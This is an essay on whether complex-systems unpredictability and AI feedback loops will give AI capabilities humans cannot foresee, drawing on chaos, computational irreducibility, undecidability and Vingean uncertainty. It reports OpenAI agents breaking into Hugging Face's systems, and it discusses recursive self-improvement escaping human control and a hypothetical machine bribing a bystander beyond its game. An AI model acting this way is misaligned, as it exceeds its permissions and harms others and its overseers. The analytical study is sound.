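# Unpredictability in complex systems and whether AI feedback loops will produce capabilities humans cannot anticipate

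## The claim and the argument for it

Most software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. But engineers create the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that came into wide use in the 2020s by running a learning procedure on a very large amount of data, and then test them to find out what they can do. Sometimes the systems can do things the engineers did not expect. Many researchers and commentators argue that AI will therefore acquire abilities that no human can foresee. Their argument rests on three claims: AI systems are complex systems, hard to predict in the way that weather and economies are; the human writing they learn from does not limit them; and AI has begun to take part in its own improvement.

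### How the systems learn

The debate centres on language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have many billions of parameters.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network works through an enormous collection of text. At each point, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates the error, called the loss. If the network gave the right token a probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, which is close to 0 when *p* is nearly 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2, and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction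 that would have reduced the loss, and repeats the process on further batches of text an immense number of times.

People want a model to do things like solve an equation or find the fault in a program, which researchers call downstream tasks. A model's loss is related to its performance on these tasks, but only loosely. Text contains worked sums, so a network that predicts the digits after an equals sign has to get the answer somehow, even though nobody trained it specifically to add. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that many people were surprised that predicting the next word led to writing code and recalling facts.

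Developers usually add a later stage called reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ways of answering more likely. This method requires a way to score answers but not human examples of good ones, which matters for the argument about the limits of human data.

### Complex systems and feedback

A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to derive from the individual parts. A flock of starlings is a common example. Each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close, but a person could study one bird for years without learning how the flock will swerve around a tower. A trained network may also be a complex system, because each of its billions of parameters acts on results that other parameters have shaped.

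Feedback occurs when the output of a process changes its later input. In a negative loop, the effect counteracts the original change. For example, a thermostat turns the heating off when the room gets warm, which keeps the temperature near its setting. A positive loop amplifies the change, whether or not the result is desirable. When a microphone is beside its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the speaker plays the hum louder, and the microphone picks up the louder hum. Within a second or so, the hum has become a loud howl.

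A positive loop does not have to grow without limit, though, and much of the later dispute depends on this. Suppose each trip round the loop returns *g* times the change that went in. A change of size 1 then grows to 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *g*) for any *g* below 1. If *g* is one half, the loop doubles the original change and stops there. If *g* is 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something else stops it, such as the amplifier reaching its maximum power. Moving the microphone back a few metres leaves the loop in place but lowers *g* enough to stop the howling.

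### From Wiener to Pachocki

The idea that machines might do things their makers cannot foresee is older than language models. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued for it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

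Wiener's example was checkers. IBM had developed programs that judged each possible move by a weighted list of factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. The learning versions also periodically reviewed past games to work out which weights correlated best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it, using tactics that person might not have foreseen. Wiener thought people could probably work out what the machine was doing eventually, but he worried that they would do so too late. He saw human control as itself a feedback process, which fails when information arrives too late to act on, as when a driver can't react in time to keep the car from hitting a wall.

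Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, went beyond machines that outplay their makers to machines that drive progress itself. He first published the idea in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, as he records in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He set it out in full ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge took up the statistician I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and he expected the resulting runaway to end forecasting. He called this moment the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought the event that set it off would likely surprise people, perhaps even the researchers involved.

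On 6 September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, made a version of the claim in his essay *An Alien Mind*. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of repeating one simple optimisation step with a vast amount of computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the result, he writes, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". Large training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. As AI passes humans on more measures, it is also getting harder to tell exactly how capable it is. Pachocki expects the systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development". He bases his expectation that progress can continue into that stage on internal results, which outsiders cannot check.

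### The argument in five premises

None of these writers lays the case out step by step. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Learning systems grow their abilities; nobody designs them.
2. Nobody can predict systems of this sort.
3. Human training data does not cap what they can do.
4. Their development contains positive feedback loops.
5. Such loops produce new kinds of ability, and not only faster progress in familiar ones.

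**Therefore:** AI systems will acquire capabilities that humans cannot anticipate.

Premise 1 roughly describes the training procedure above, in which engineers choose the network, the data and the scoring method, and the abilities appear afterwards. Premise 2 is much stronger and does not follow from premise 1 alone. A farmer, for example, does not design wheat but still has a fair idea of the harvest. The believer appeals to complex systems to support premise 2, arguing that a trained network is more like the weather a month from now than like a wheat field.

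Premise 3 rules out one objection to the argument. If a system that learned from human writing could never do more than humans have done, people could in principle list all its abilities beforehand, even if some of them surprised its makers. Wiener's opponents said that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, and the modern version of their view replaces the programmer with the training data.

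The usual candidate for premise 4 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the systems that succeed them. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes version one of a model producing a better version two, which produces a better version three, without human engineers in between. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a hypothesised "runaway feedback loop" that would start once AI could do all of AI development by itself. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a slower loop through hardware, in which AI workers earn revenue that pays for more chips, and the chips run more AI workers and train better ones. The self-improvement loop is not yet closed. OpenAI's own account, which Fortune (2026) reported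 alongside Pachocki's essay, was that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The conclusion needs premise 5, which is easy to overlook, because a loop might only bring forward capabilities that were coming anyway. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a different kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life, and allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might be different. Vinge offered this as an analogy. It clarifies what premise 5 asserts but doesn't explain how feedback would produce such a change in a mind.

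### Level, timing, kind and act

The claim is incomplete unless it specifies what people cannot anticipate. A forecast about an AI system may concern its *level* (how capable it is overall), *timing* (when it reaches a given level), *kind* of ability (which particular things it can do) or *acts* (what it does in a given case).

Wiener's checkers program is a small example that shows all of these. Its level was high enough to beat its programmer, and the timing was 10 to 20 hours of play. The kind of ability it had was uneven. It played most of the game well but was clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because it kept to a single strategy that no longer fitted once the board was nearly empty. An act was any one move. Somebody who knew the program could have forecast fairly well how the next one like it would turn out, including its trouble with the end game, without being able to predict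 which piece it would move next.

With present systems, too, the claim depends on what is said to be unforeseeable. Pachocki confidently forecasts further jumps in capability at least as large as those of the last few years, so he does not treat the *level* of capability as unforeseeable, which would mean that past progress gives no guide to the next few years. He does find it increasingly hard to measure the level that a system has already reached.

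A forecaster can be right about the level of capability AI will reach and badly wrong about when it will get there. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has made a more specific estimate. According to the Hindustan Times article, he sees a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement. An unforeseeable date would make it harder to have safeguards ready in time, even if everyone agreed on what was coming.

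Three-digit addition is a standard example of ignorance about *kind*. Krakauer and colleagues repeat figures from an earlier survey in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Anyone who had seen only the two smaller models would have had little reason to expect that the third could add. Researchers disagree about how abrupt such jumps really are. Ignorance about kind is a particular problem for safety testing, because testers look for abilities that somebody has already thought of.

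Unforeseeable *acts* are the most familiar case, and they can occur even when everything else is forecast well. In Pachocki's example, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did not try to manipulate people, which was one boundary, but they crossed others, against the spirit of their training. Their developers knew the agents were very capable, but not which lessons from training would hold in a new situation.

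Believers in the claim cannot show that the overall capability of future systems is unpredictable just by pointing to a strange act. Sceptics can point to a smooth trend in overall capability, but that trend doesn't show that anyone can list the specific abilities that will come with it.

### The doubters

The best-known critics object to different things. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who work on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, object to premise 2. They ask what "cannot be predicted" means, and point out that in their field, emergence makes it possible to describe a system more simply and so predict it with less computation.

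Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, disputes Premise 3. In a February 2026 speech that Hindustan Times reported in *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he called language models largely a store of knowledge that humans have already digested, and said that training on text alone cannot reach human-level intelligence. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, which is close to all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, taking in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. Both come to roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun grants that language models are strong in code, mathematics and law, and he has founded a company to build AI of a different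 design, so his objection is to relying on text alone, not to the possibility of more capable machines.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects superhuman performance in fields such as formal mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers. But he disputes the strength of premise 4. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts *g*, as defined earlier, well below 1. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. The measurements are still in dispute. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's case with a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR guesses, from partly secret data,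 that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

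## What it means for a complex system to be unpredictable

Premise 2 of the argument is that nobody can predict the kind of systems that learning produces. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that some kinds of prediction are impossible, which seems to support the premise, but "unpredictable" covers three separate obstacles. In a *chaotic* system, a small error in the forecaster's knowledge of the initial state grows exponentially. In a *computationally irreducible* system, no calculation reaches the exact outcome in fewer steps than the system itself takes. A question about a class of systems is *undecidable* if no single procedure answers it correctly for every system in the class.

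Someone could forecast a chaotic system if they knew its exact starting state, and could run an irreducible process ahead of time if they had a faster computer, but neither advantage would let them decide an undecidable question.

### Chaos

Even a simple system can be chaotic. The logistic map, for example, takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeats. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then about 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and 0.088. The rule involves no randomness, so anyone who starts from exactly 0.3 will get the same numbers.

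If the starting value is slightly wrong, each step multiplies the error by about 4 − 8*x*, ignoring the sign, so the error nearly quadruples when *x* is close to 0 or 1 and nearly vanishes when *x* is close to one half. *Lyapunov Exponent* (Knill, 2005), a handout for a mathematics course, shows that over many steps the error doubles per step on average. (The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which errors grow, and here it equals log 2.) After *n* steps, an initial error ε has become about 2ⁿε. If the starting value is off by one part in ten billion, the error is as large as the whole range after about 33 steps, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Making the starting value a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

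The doubling is easier to see in the quantity *y* = (2/π) arcsin √*x*, which Weisstein uses in *Logistic Map--r=4* and which also runs from 0 to 1. Each step doubles *y* and, if the result is more than 1, subtracts it from 2. Doubling a number written in binary moves all its digits one place to the left, so digits that were once too small to matter keep moving towards the front. Ten decimal digits hold about as much information as 33 binary ones, so knowing the starting value to ten decimal digits no longer helps predict the map's value after about 33 steps.

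The same change of scale also gives a forecast that does not become less accurate with time. Over a long run, the values of *y* spread evenly between 0 and 1. Since *x* is below 0.25 exactly when *y* is below 1/3, exactly one third of the values of *x* are below 0.25 in the long run. This holds for almost every starting value (0.75 is an exception, because the rule sends it back to 0.75). A forecaster who cannot predict *x* at step 40 can still predict that about 333,000 of the next million values will be below 0.25.

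Small errors can grow quickly in physical systems. According to the research group AI Impacts, the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disc, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disc after 12 bounces. The best-known case is the atmosphere. Quanta Magazine's *The Climate Change Paradox* (2025) describes how Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, noticed in 1961 that tiny differences at the start of his simulations grew until the runs had nothing in common. He later concluded that weather forecasts would have little value beyond two weeks, however good the methods became.

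Yet climate scientists are confident that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2 to 4 degrees Celsius. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius, working from a far cruder picture of the climate, estimated 2 to 5. In the 1960s Syukuro Manabe calculated the warming with a model of the atmosphere at a single location. His model included a positive feedback loop that doubles the total warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. In the earlier notation, *g* is about one half. So people can sometimes predict how a chaotic system with a positive feedback loop will respond to a large push.

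The climate also shows the limits of this kind of forecast. Clouds both trap heat and reflect sunlight, and uncertainty about their net effect has barely shrunk since Manabe's work. Recent measurements suggest that the Earth is taking in more energy than the best models predicted. An engineer building a bridge in North Carolina needs to know the heaviest rainfall there in 2100, which even a correct forecast of the global average temperature doesn't provide.

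### Irreducibility and Wolfram's argument about AI

*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) uses bacteria to explain what a shortcut is. Suppose a population starts with one bacterium, every bacterium divides in two each generation, and none die. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs more than a billion additions to calculate the population after 30 generations. A program that doubles the total each generation needs 30 steps, and one that uses the formula 2ⁿ needs even fewer.

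The logistic map also has a shortcut, so a system can be chaotic without being irreducible. Weisstein gives a formula that jumps straight to step *n*: *x*ₙ = ½[1 − cos(2ⁿ arccos(1 − 2*x*₀))]. A forecaster who knows the starting value *x*₀ to only ten digits still can't predict far ahead, because the factor 2ⁿ also multiplies the error.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that there is no shortcut to predicting many systems. He often uses elementary cellular automata as examples. An elementary cellular automaton starts with a row of cells, each black or white. A rule sets the colour of every cell in the next row according to the colours of the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour combinations, and a rule picks black or white for each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Under some of them, the rows soon become uniform or start to repeat. Others,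 such as rule 30, produce patterns that look random, and rule 110 produces a mixture of order and disorder. The forecaster knows the first row exactly, so there is none of the measurement error that makes chaotic systems hard to predict. But Wolfram believes that the only way to find the exact millionth row under rules like 30 and 110 is to work through all the rows before it.

Wolfram bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can do equally sophisticated computations. If so, a human brain or a supercomputer is no more sophisticated than the automaton, and has no general way to predict what it will do faster than it runs. The principle is a conjecture, and Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that Wolfram offers no formal proof. Matthew Cook did prove that rule 110, given the right first row, can carry out any computation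 that any computer can, but Wolfram extends the idea to most complicated automata and to nature.

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, applies computational irreducibility to AI. A trained network is still a computational system. If its behaviour or its environment is irreducible, nobody can work out everything that will follow from the rules or examples its makers gave it. Looking inside the network won't yield a short explanation, because a full explanation has to include every step of the computation. Tests help only with the cases that somebody tries. So nobody can guarantee that an AI will "never do anything bad", and the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to deny the system the full power of computation. Wolfram thinks this would sacrifice a lot, and Mangu-Ward, in *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, records his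 view that an AI restricted to predictable behaviour "can't do very much".

Wolfram also concedes that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that are predictable with limited effort. For instance, he says the leftmost cell of an automaton might always be black. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he describes science as mostly finding such pockets and working inside them. He expects people to find some in the behaviour of AI systems by measuring aggregates, as physicists do, though in 2023 he thought they were starting almost from scratch.

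Wolfram also conceded that the single pass through the network that ChatGPT uses to produce each token is too "shallow" for irreducibility. The network does take its own earlier output as input, which could in principle allow any computation, but in March 2023 Wolfram guessed that ChatGPT made little use of this. Newer systems often write out long stretches of working before they answer, and they run programs as they go, so more of what they do may now be irreducible.

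One of Wolfram's experiments illustrates prediction without a shortcut. He trained a small neural network, with about 800,000 parameters, on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's evolution to predict the bottom half of a pattern from the top half. The network was basically right where the pattern was simple, but where it was complicated, the network was often "vaguely right" and missed the details.

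### Asking a coarser question

In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, two physicists at the University of Illinois, looked for a more systematic way to make approximate predictions. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* describes their attempt to coarse-grain all 256 elementary automata. Coarse-graining means describing a system with a few summary quantities and ignoring the fine detail. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as central to emergence.

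Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of *N* and replaced each block with a single symbol, using a fixed table that discarded information. They then looked for a new rule that worked on the symbols alone. For any first row, running the original automaton for *N* × *t* steps and then converting the result to symbols had to give the same answer as converting the first row to symbols and running the new rule for *t* steps.

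Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. If we group its cells in threes and call a block black only if all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Solid black regions therefore shrink from the edges until they are gone. The fine detail of rule 146 still looks random, but we can predict what will happen to its large black patches.

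Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules, though not all of the descriptions were simple enough to use for prediction. They found none for the other 16, which include rule 30, and didn't know whether this was due to a lack of computing power or a deeper reason.

The result is weaker than the count suggests. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be proven irreducible, and the predictable description they found for it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so if the summary marks only blocks of five cells with that pattern, every mark disappears after one step and none comes back. This prediction is correct but has little use. Rule 146 has a more informative summary, but nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld proved that irreducibility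 doesn't exclude useful prediction by describing an automaton that runs rule 110 and rule 128 side by side, where an observer can ignore the rule 110 half, although they built the predictable part into this example.

Physics provides better evidence that useful summaries are common. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office. The path of each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but a thermometer on the wall still gives a steady reading.

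### How good a prediction has to be

Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, has a more general objection. He examines each attempt to define "irreducible" precisely and asks what it would rule out.

A process can be called irreducible if no other method of reaching its result has a number of steps that grows more slowly as the task gets longer. But growth rates only determine which method is faster for sufficiently long tasks. In one version of the bacteria example, a method whose workload grows exponentially finishes sooner than a linear method padded with extra steps until about the tenth generation. Irreducibility can also mean that predicting the process is as hard as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of towns. By one estimate, a computer made of every atom in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries to find the exact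 answer for 100 towns. Yet people routinely find good routes with approximate methods, and in some reported research an amoeba found approximate solutions to similar problems. Under each definition, irreducibility rules out prediction only for all cases at once, over unlimited time, or with perfect precision.

He adds that no science meets those standards, because prediction comes in degrees. Weather forecasters use the Brier score to measure how accurate their forecasts are. For each forecast, they subtract 1 from the probability given to the outcome that happened and 0 from the probability given to each of the others, then square the results and add them up. The score is the average of these sums over all the forecasts. With two possible outcomes, a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Suppose it rains on ten days in a row. Someone who predicts six of them correctly and is always 60 percent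 confident scores 0.48. Someone who makes the same predictions with 90 percent confidence scores 0.66, which is worse, because the extra confidence wasn't justified.

Irreducibility doesn't show that a system is unpredictable by ordinary scientific standards. Those who argue from it could require perfect forecasts instead, but then everything in nature would be unpredictable, including eclipses, and the word would no longer distinguish complex systems from others.

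I think this succeeds against the claim that irreducible systems are unforeseeable in general, but Wolfram's point about guarantees survives it.

A promise that an AI will never do a certain thing covers every case, so it demands the highest standard of prediction. Predicting 99.9 percent of an agent's actions would be excellent by any scientific measure, but an agent that took a million actions a day would still take a thousand that nobody had predicted, and one of them might be to break into another company's servers.

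### Undecidability

The third obstacle is the halting problem, which comes from Alan Turing's work of 1936. Some programs finish and give a result, and others run forever. Turing asked whether any procedure could determine which of these an arbitrary program would do. If such a procedure, *H*, existed, somebody could write a program *D* that takes the text of any program, uses *H* to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. When *D* is given its own text, it runs forever if *H* returns "halts" and halts if *H* returns "runs forever". *H* is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

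In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's proof that no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Rice's theorem covers any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program prints a certain word. For any program *P*, somebody could write a second program that runs *P* silently and prints the word only if *P* finishes. Checking the second program would then reveal whether *P* halts, which contradicts Turing's proof.

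The theorem proves that no single method works for all programs. It does not prove that every method fails on some particular program, so it may still be possible to tell whether a given AI system will ever do something harmful. A checker can be correct about a great many programs and return "unknown" for the rest.

Turing machines are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), the work of a large online collaboration, settles whether each of 181,385,789 such machines halts when it starts on a blank tape, which was enough to cover every machine with five internal states and two symbols. The collaboration used programs called deciders. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes deciders that each recognise one type of endless behaviour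 and otherwise return "unknown". In the final proof, the deciders could not settle 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these enters its endless loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many for any computer to run, but the collaboration proved that it never halts.

Experts had expected much less progress. Tibor Radó, who invented the problem, wrote in 1963 that even the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of that case twenty years later, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

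For some individual programs, though, it is very hard to tell whether they halt. Programmers have built a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so anyone who could tell whether it halts would settle a question that has been open since 1742. Nobody has been able to determine whether some six-state machines halt. Someone who believes AI is unpredictable could argue that a large AI system is more like these machines than like the five-state ones, but would need evidence about that system, which Turing's and Rice's theorems don't provide.

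Physicists have also found questions about physical systems that no general method can answer. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes an imaginary pinball machine, designed by Cris Moore in 1990, whose bouncing ball carries out a computation. Even someone who knew the machine's exact state would have no general method for determining whether the ball will ever come out. Toby Cubitt and two colleagues later proved that no general method can determine whether a material has an energy gap above its lowest state. Naoto Shiraishi, who proved a related result, said that "if you think too generally, you will fail," but theorists may still be able to calculate the gap for a particular material such as copper.

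All these proofs also depend on something infinite, such as an endless tape or a ball whose position has infinitely many decimal places. Some researchers conclude that the results have no practical importance, while Moore replies that scientists need infinite models to understand finite things. The finite description is the relevant one for a language model, which performs a limited number of operations for each token and whose developers can limit the length of its answers. They can find out what it will do with a particular prompt and particular random choices by running it. They can't run it on every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. That difficulty comes from the number of cases and doesn't depend on Turing's theorem.

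### What is left of premise 2

Premise 2 is strongest when it concerns *acts*. When an agent works on the internet for hours, each thing it does changes what it sees next, so a small early difference can greatly change what it does later, much as in the weather. Its developers can run copies of it beforehand, but they can't reproduce everything the real one will encounter. They may be able to predict how often it will do a certain kind of thing, but not when or where.

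The *level* of a system's capability summarizes a great many acts, so it is more like the share of time that *x* spends below 0.25 than the value of *x* at step 40. None of the three obstacles prevents anyone from forecasting it. Similarly, someone can predict that a stronger chess player will win without predicting the moves, an example of what writers on AI call Vingean uncertainty. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that such forecasts will work. Manabe could start from the physics of heat and radiation, but nobody has an equally well-established theory of how capable a network will become, so forecasters have to rely on patterns they find by measurement.

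*Kind* is harder to place. Whether the next model will be able to add three-digit numbers is a question about its average success over many sums, which is coarser than a question about any one answer but much more specific than a question about overall capability. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for the summaries that followed a rule of their own, and for 16 automata they found none. Researchers likewise have to study AI systems to find out whether particular abilities follow such a rule, and no theorem about chaos, irreducibility or undecidability settles the question in advance.

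## Predicting a system smarter than the predictor, and ideas nobody has had

Chaos and irreducibility make storms and cellular automata hard to predict, although neither is intelligent. Two other arguments for unpredictability are about what the forecaster knows, so they would apply even to a perfectly orderly system. One compares the forecaster with a more intelligent agent, and the other compares people today with people who will know more.

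### The stronger chess player

Vernor Vinge first met the problem as a fiction writer. He once tried a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI and mathematics reference site Arbital, quotes this anecdote and uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to state the difficulty more precisely.

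1. Suppose someone can predict the exact move that Deep Blue will make in any position.
2. That person can then make the same move whenever the position comes up.
3. So that person plays chess as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue is the better player.
5. So the person can't predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position.

This argument works only if "predict" means predicting by one's own skill. Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its moves by running a second copy of the program. They could then have played as well as Deep Blue, but only by copying its moves. Like computational irreducibility, the argument does not rule out finding out what a system will do by running it first.

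It also rules out only perfect prediction. Many chess moves, such as retaking a piece, are obvious enough for a fair amateur to guess. But a few wrong guesses are enough to lose a game, and someone who guessed nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves, with the misses falling at random, would get through a 40-move game without a mistake about 1.5 percent of the time (0.9⁴⁰).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, asked in his 2008 essay *Expected Creative Surprises* what a weak chess player can still know about a game against Kasparov. He plays perhaps two games a year, so he can give only rough probabilities for Kasparov's next move. Suppose he does this for every position, and a computer plays each move with the probability he gave it. On every turn, his forecast would be the same for the computer as for Kasparov. Yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

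A surprising move also means opposite things in the two games. The computer's is probably a random blunder, while Kasparov's is probably a strong move whose point Yudkowsky has missed, so he should expect to lose sooner. Arbital explains that a player like Deep Blue has rated the move it chooses above all the others, so an unexpected choice is evidence that the move is better than it looks. A list of probabilities for the next move leaves this knowledge out. Following every line of play to its end would close the gap, but no human can do that.

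Vingean uncertainty means that as an agent becomes more capable, a forecaster becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the result.

Predicting the result takes some knowledge of the agent, though. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, provided that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. A reader replied under the essay that this isn't strange, since people can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C without knowing when the heating will switch on. The reply seems right, because an agent pursuing a goal works like a negative feedback loop. It corrects whatever takes it off course, so different circumstances lead to different actions but the same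 result.

A trained network's goal is harder to read than a thermostat's, which is set on the dial, or a chess program's, which is defined by the rules. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that watching the system may not be enough to identify its goal. In the paper's example, an observer has seen how an agent's choices turn out in one setting, and two different internal models of the world that the agent might have both fit everything the observer saw. If someone then intervenes to fix one of the variables, the agent does best by choosing the first option under one model and the second option under the other. The observer may still be able to rule out some decisions that no competent agent would make.

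Some guesses don't require knowing a system's goal. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could infer that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power was for, since efficient power is useful for almost any purpose.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses Vingean uncertainty to explain why it is hard to describe concretely what a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) would do. It adds that people are "not completely helpless", because they may foresee what such a system would do without knowing how it would do it. If concrete descriptions are this hard to produce, the lack of a convincing disaster story is only weak evidence that a system is safe. The uncertainty isn't evidence of disaster either, because it applies equally to a very capable system that does what its owners want.

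### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the chess argument into what he calls an impossibility result. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

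The proof establishes less than its title suggests. It shows only that nobody can predict *all* the decisions, meaning that each person will get at least one wrong. It doesn't establish how many they will miss or whether those misses matter. Yampolskiy accepts part of this, writing that statistical predictions better than chance remain possible.

The step from "same decisions" to "as smart" is also questionable. A team of people might take a year to work out what a machine decides in a second, and most of us would still call the machine smarter. The contradiction appears only if being smarter means making better decisions, however long they take.

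Yampolskiy suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. Yudkowsky's random chess computer is a counterexample, since it constantly surprises its opponent but plays badly. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI could be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, if it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

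Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI" impossible, but that safer AI is possible. The first claim doesn't follow from his proof. A novice can't predict a chess program's moves but can be quite certain that it won't knock over the board. People can sometimes guarantee that a system won't do a certain thing even when they can't predict what it will do. Wolfram's argument is a better reason to doubt guarantees about AI, because it concerns the difficulty of checking every case.

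### Known limits

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives an example in which superior intelligence gives no advantage. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, so players can fill them in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, and an ordinary person can learn never to lose. Against such a person, even a machine that plays perfectly can only draw. The person may not know which corner the machine will take next but knows that it won't win. This forecast depends only on the rules of the game, so it holds whatever the machine's goals and however intelligent it is.

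It also assumes that the machine can only play. Yudkowsky imagines one that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. *Rich domain*, a short article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, mentions a real case of transistors being used as a radio. An evolutionary algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the best, was meant to produce a clock circuit and did so by forming a radio from the transistors.

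The article calls a domain "rich" if people can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily use what they know about how it works to prove that something will never happen. It ranks noughts and crosses played in the real world as richer than Go played as pure logic, even though Go is a much harder game, because the real-world game involves a person whom the machine might bribe.

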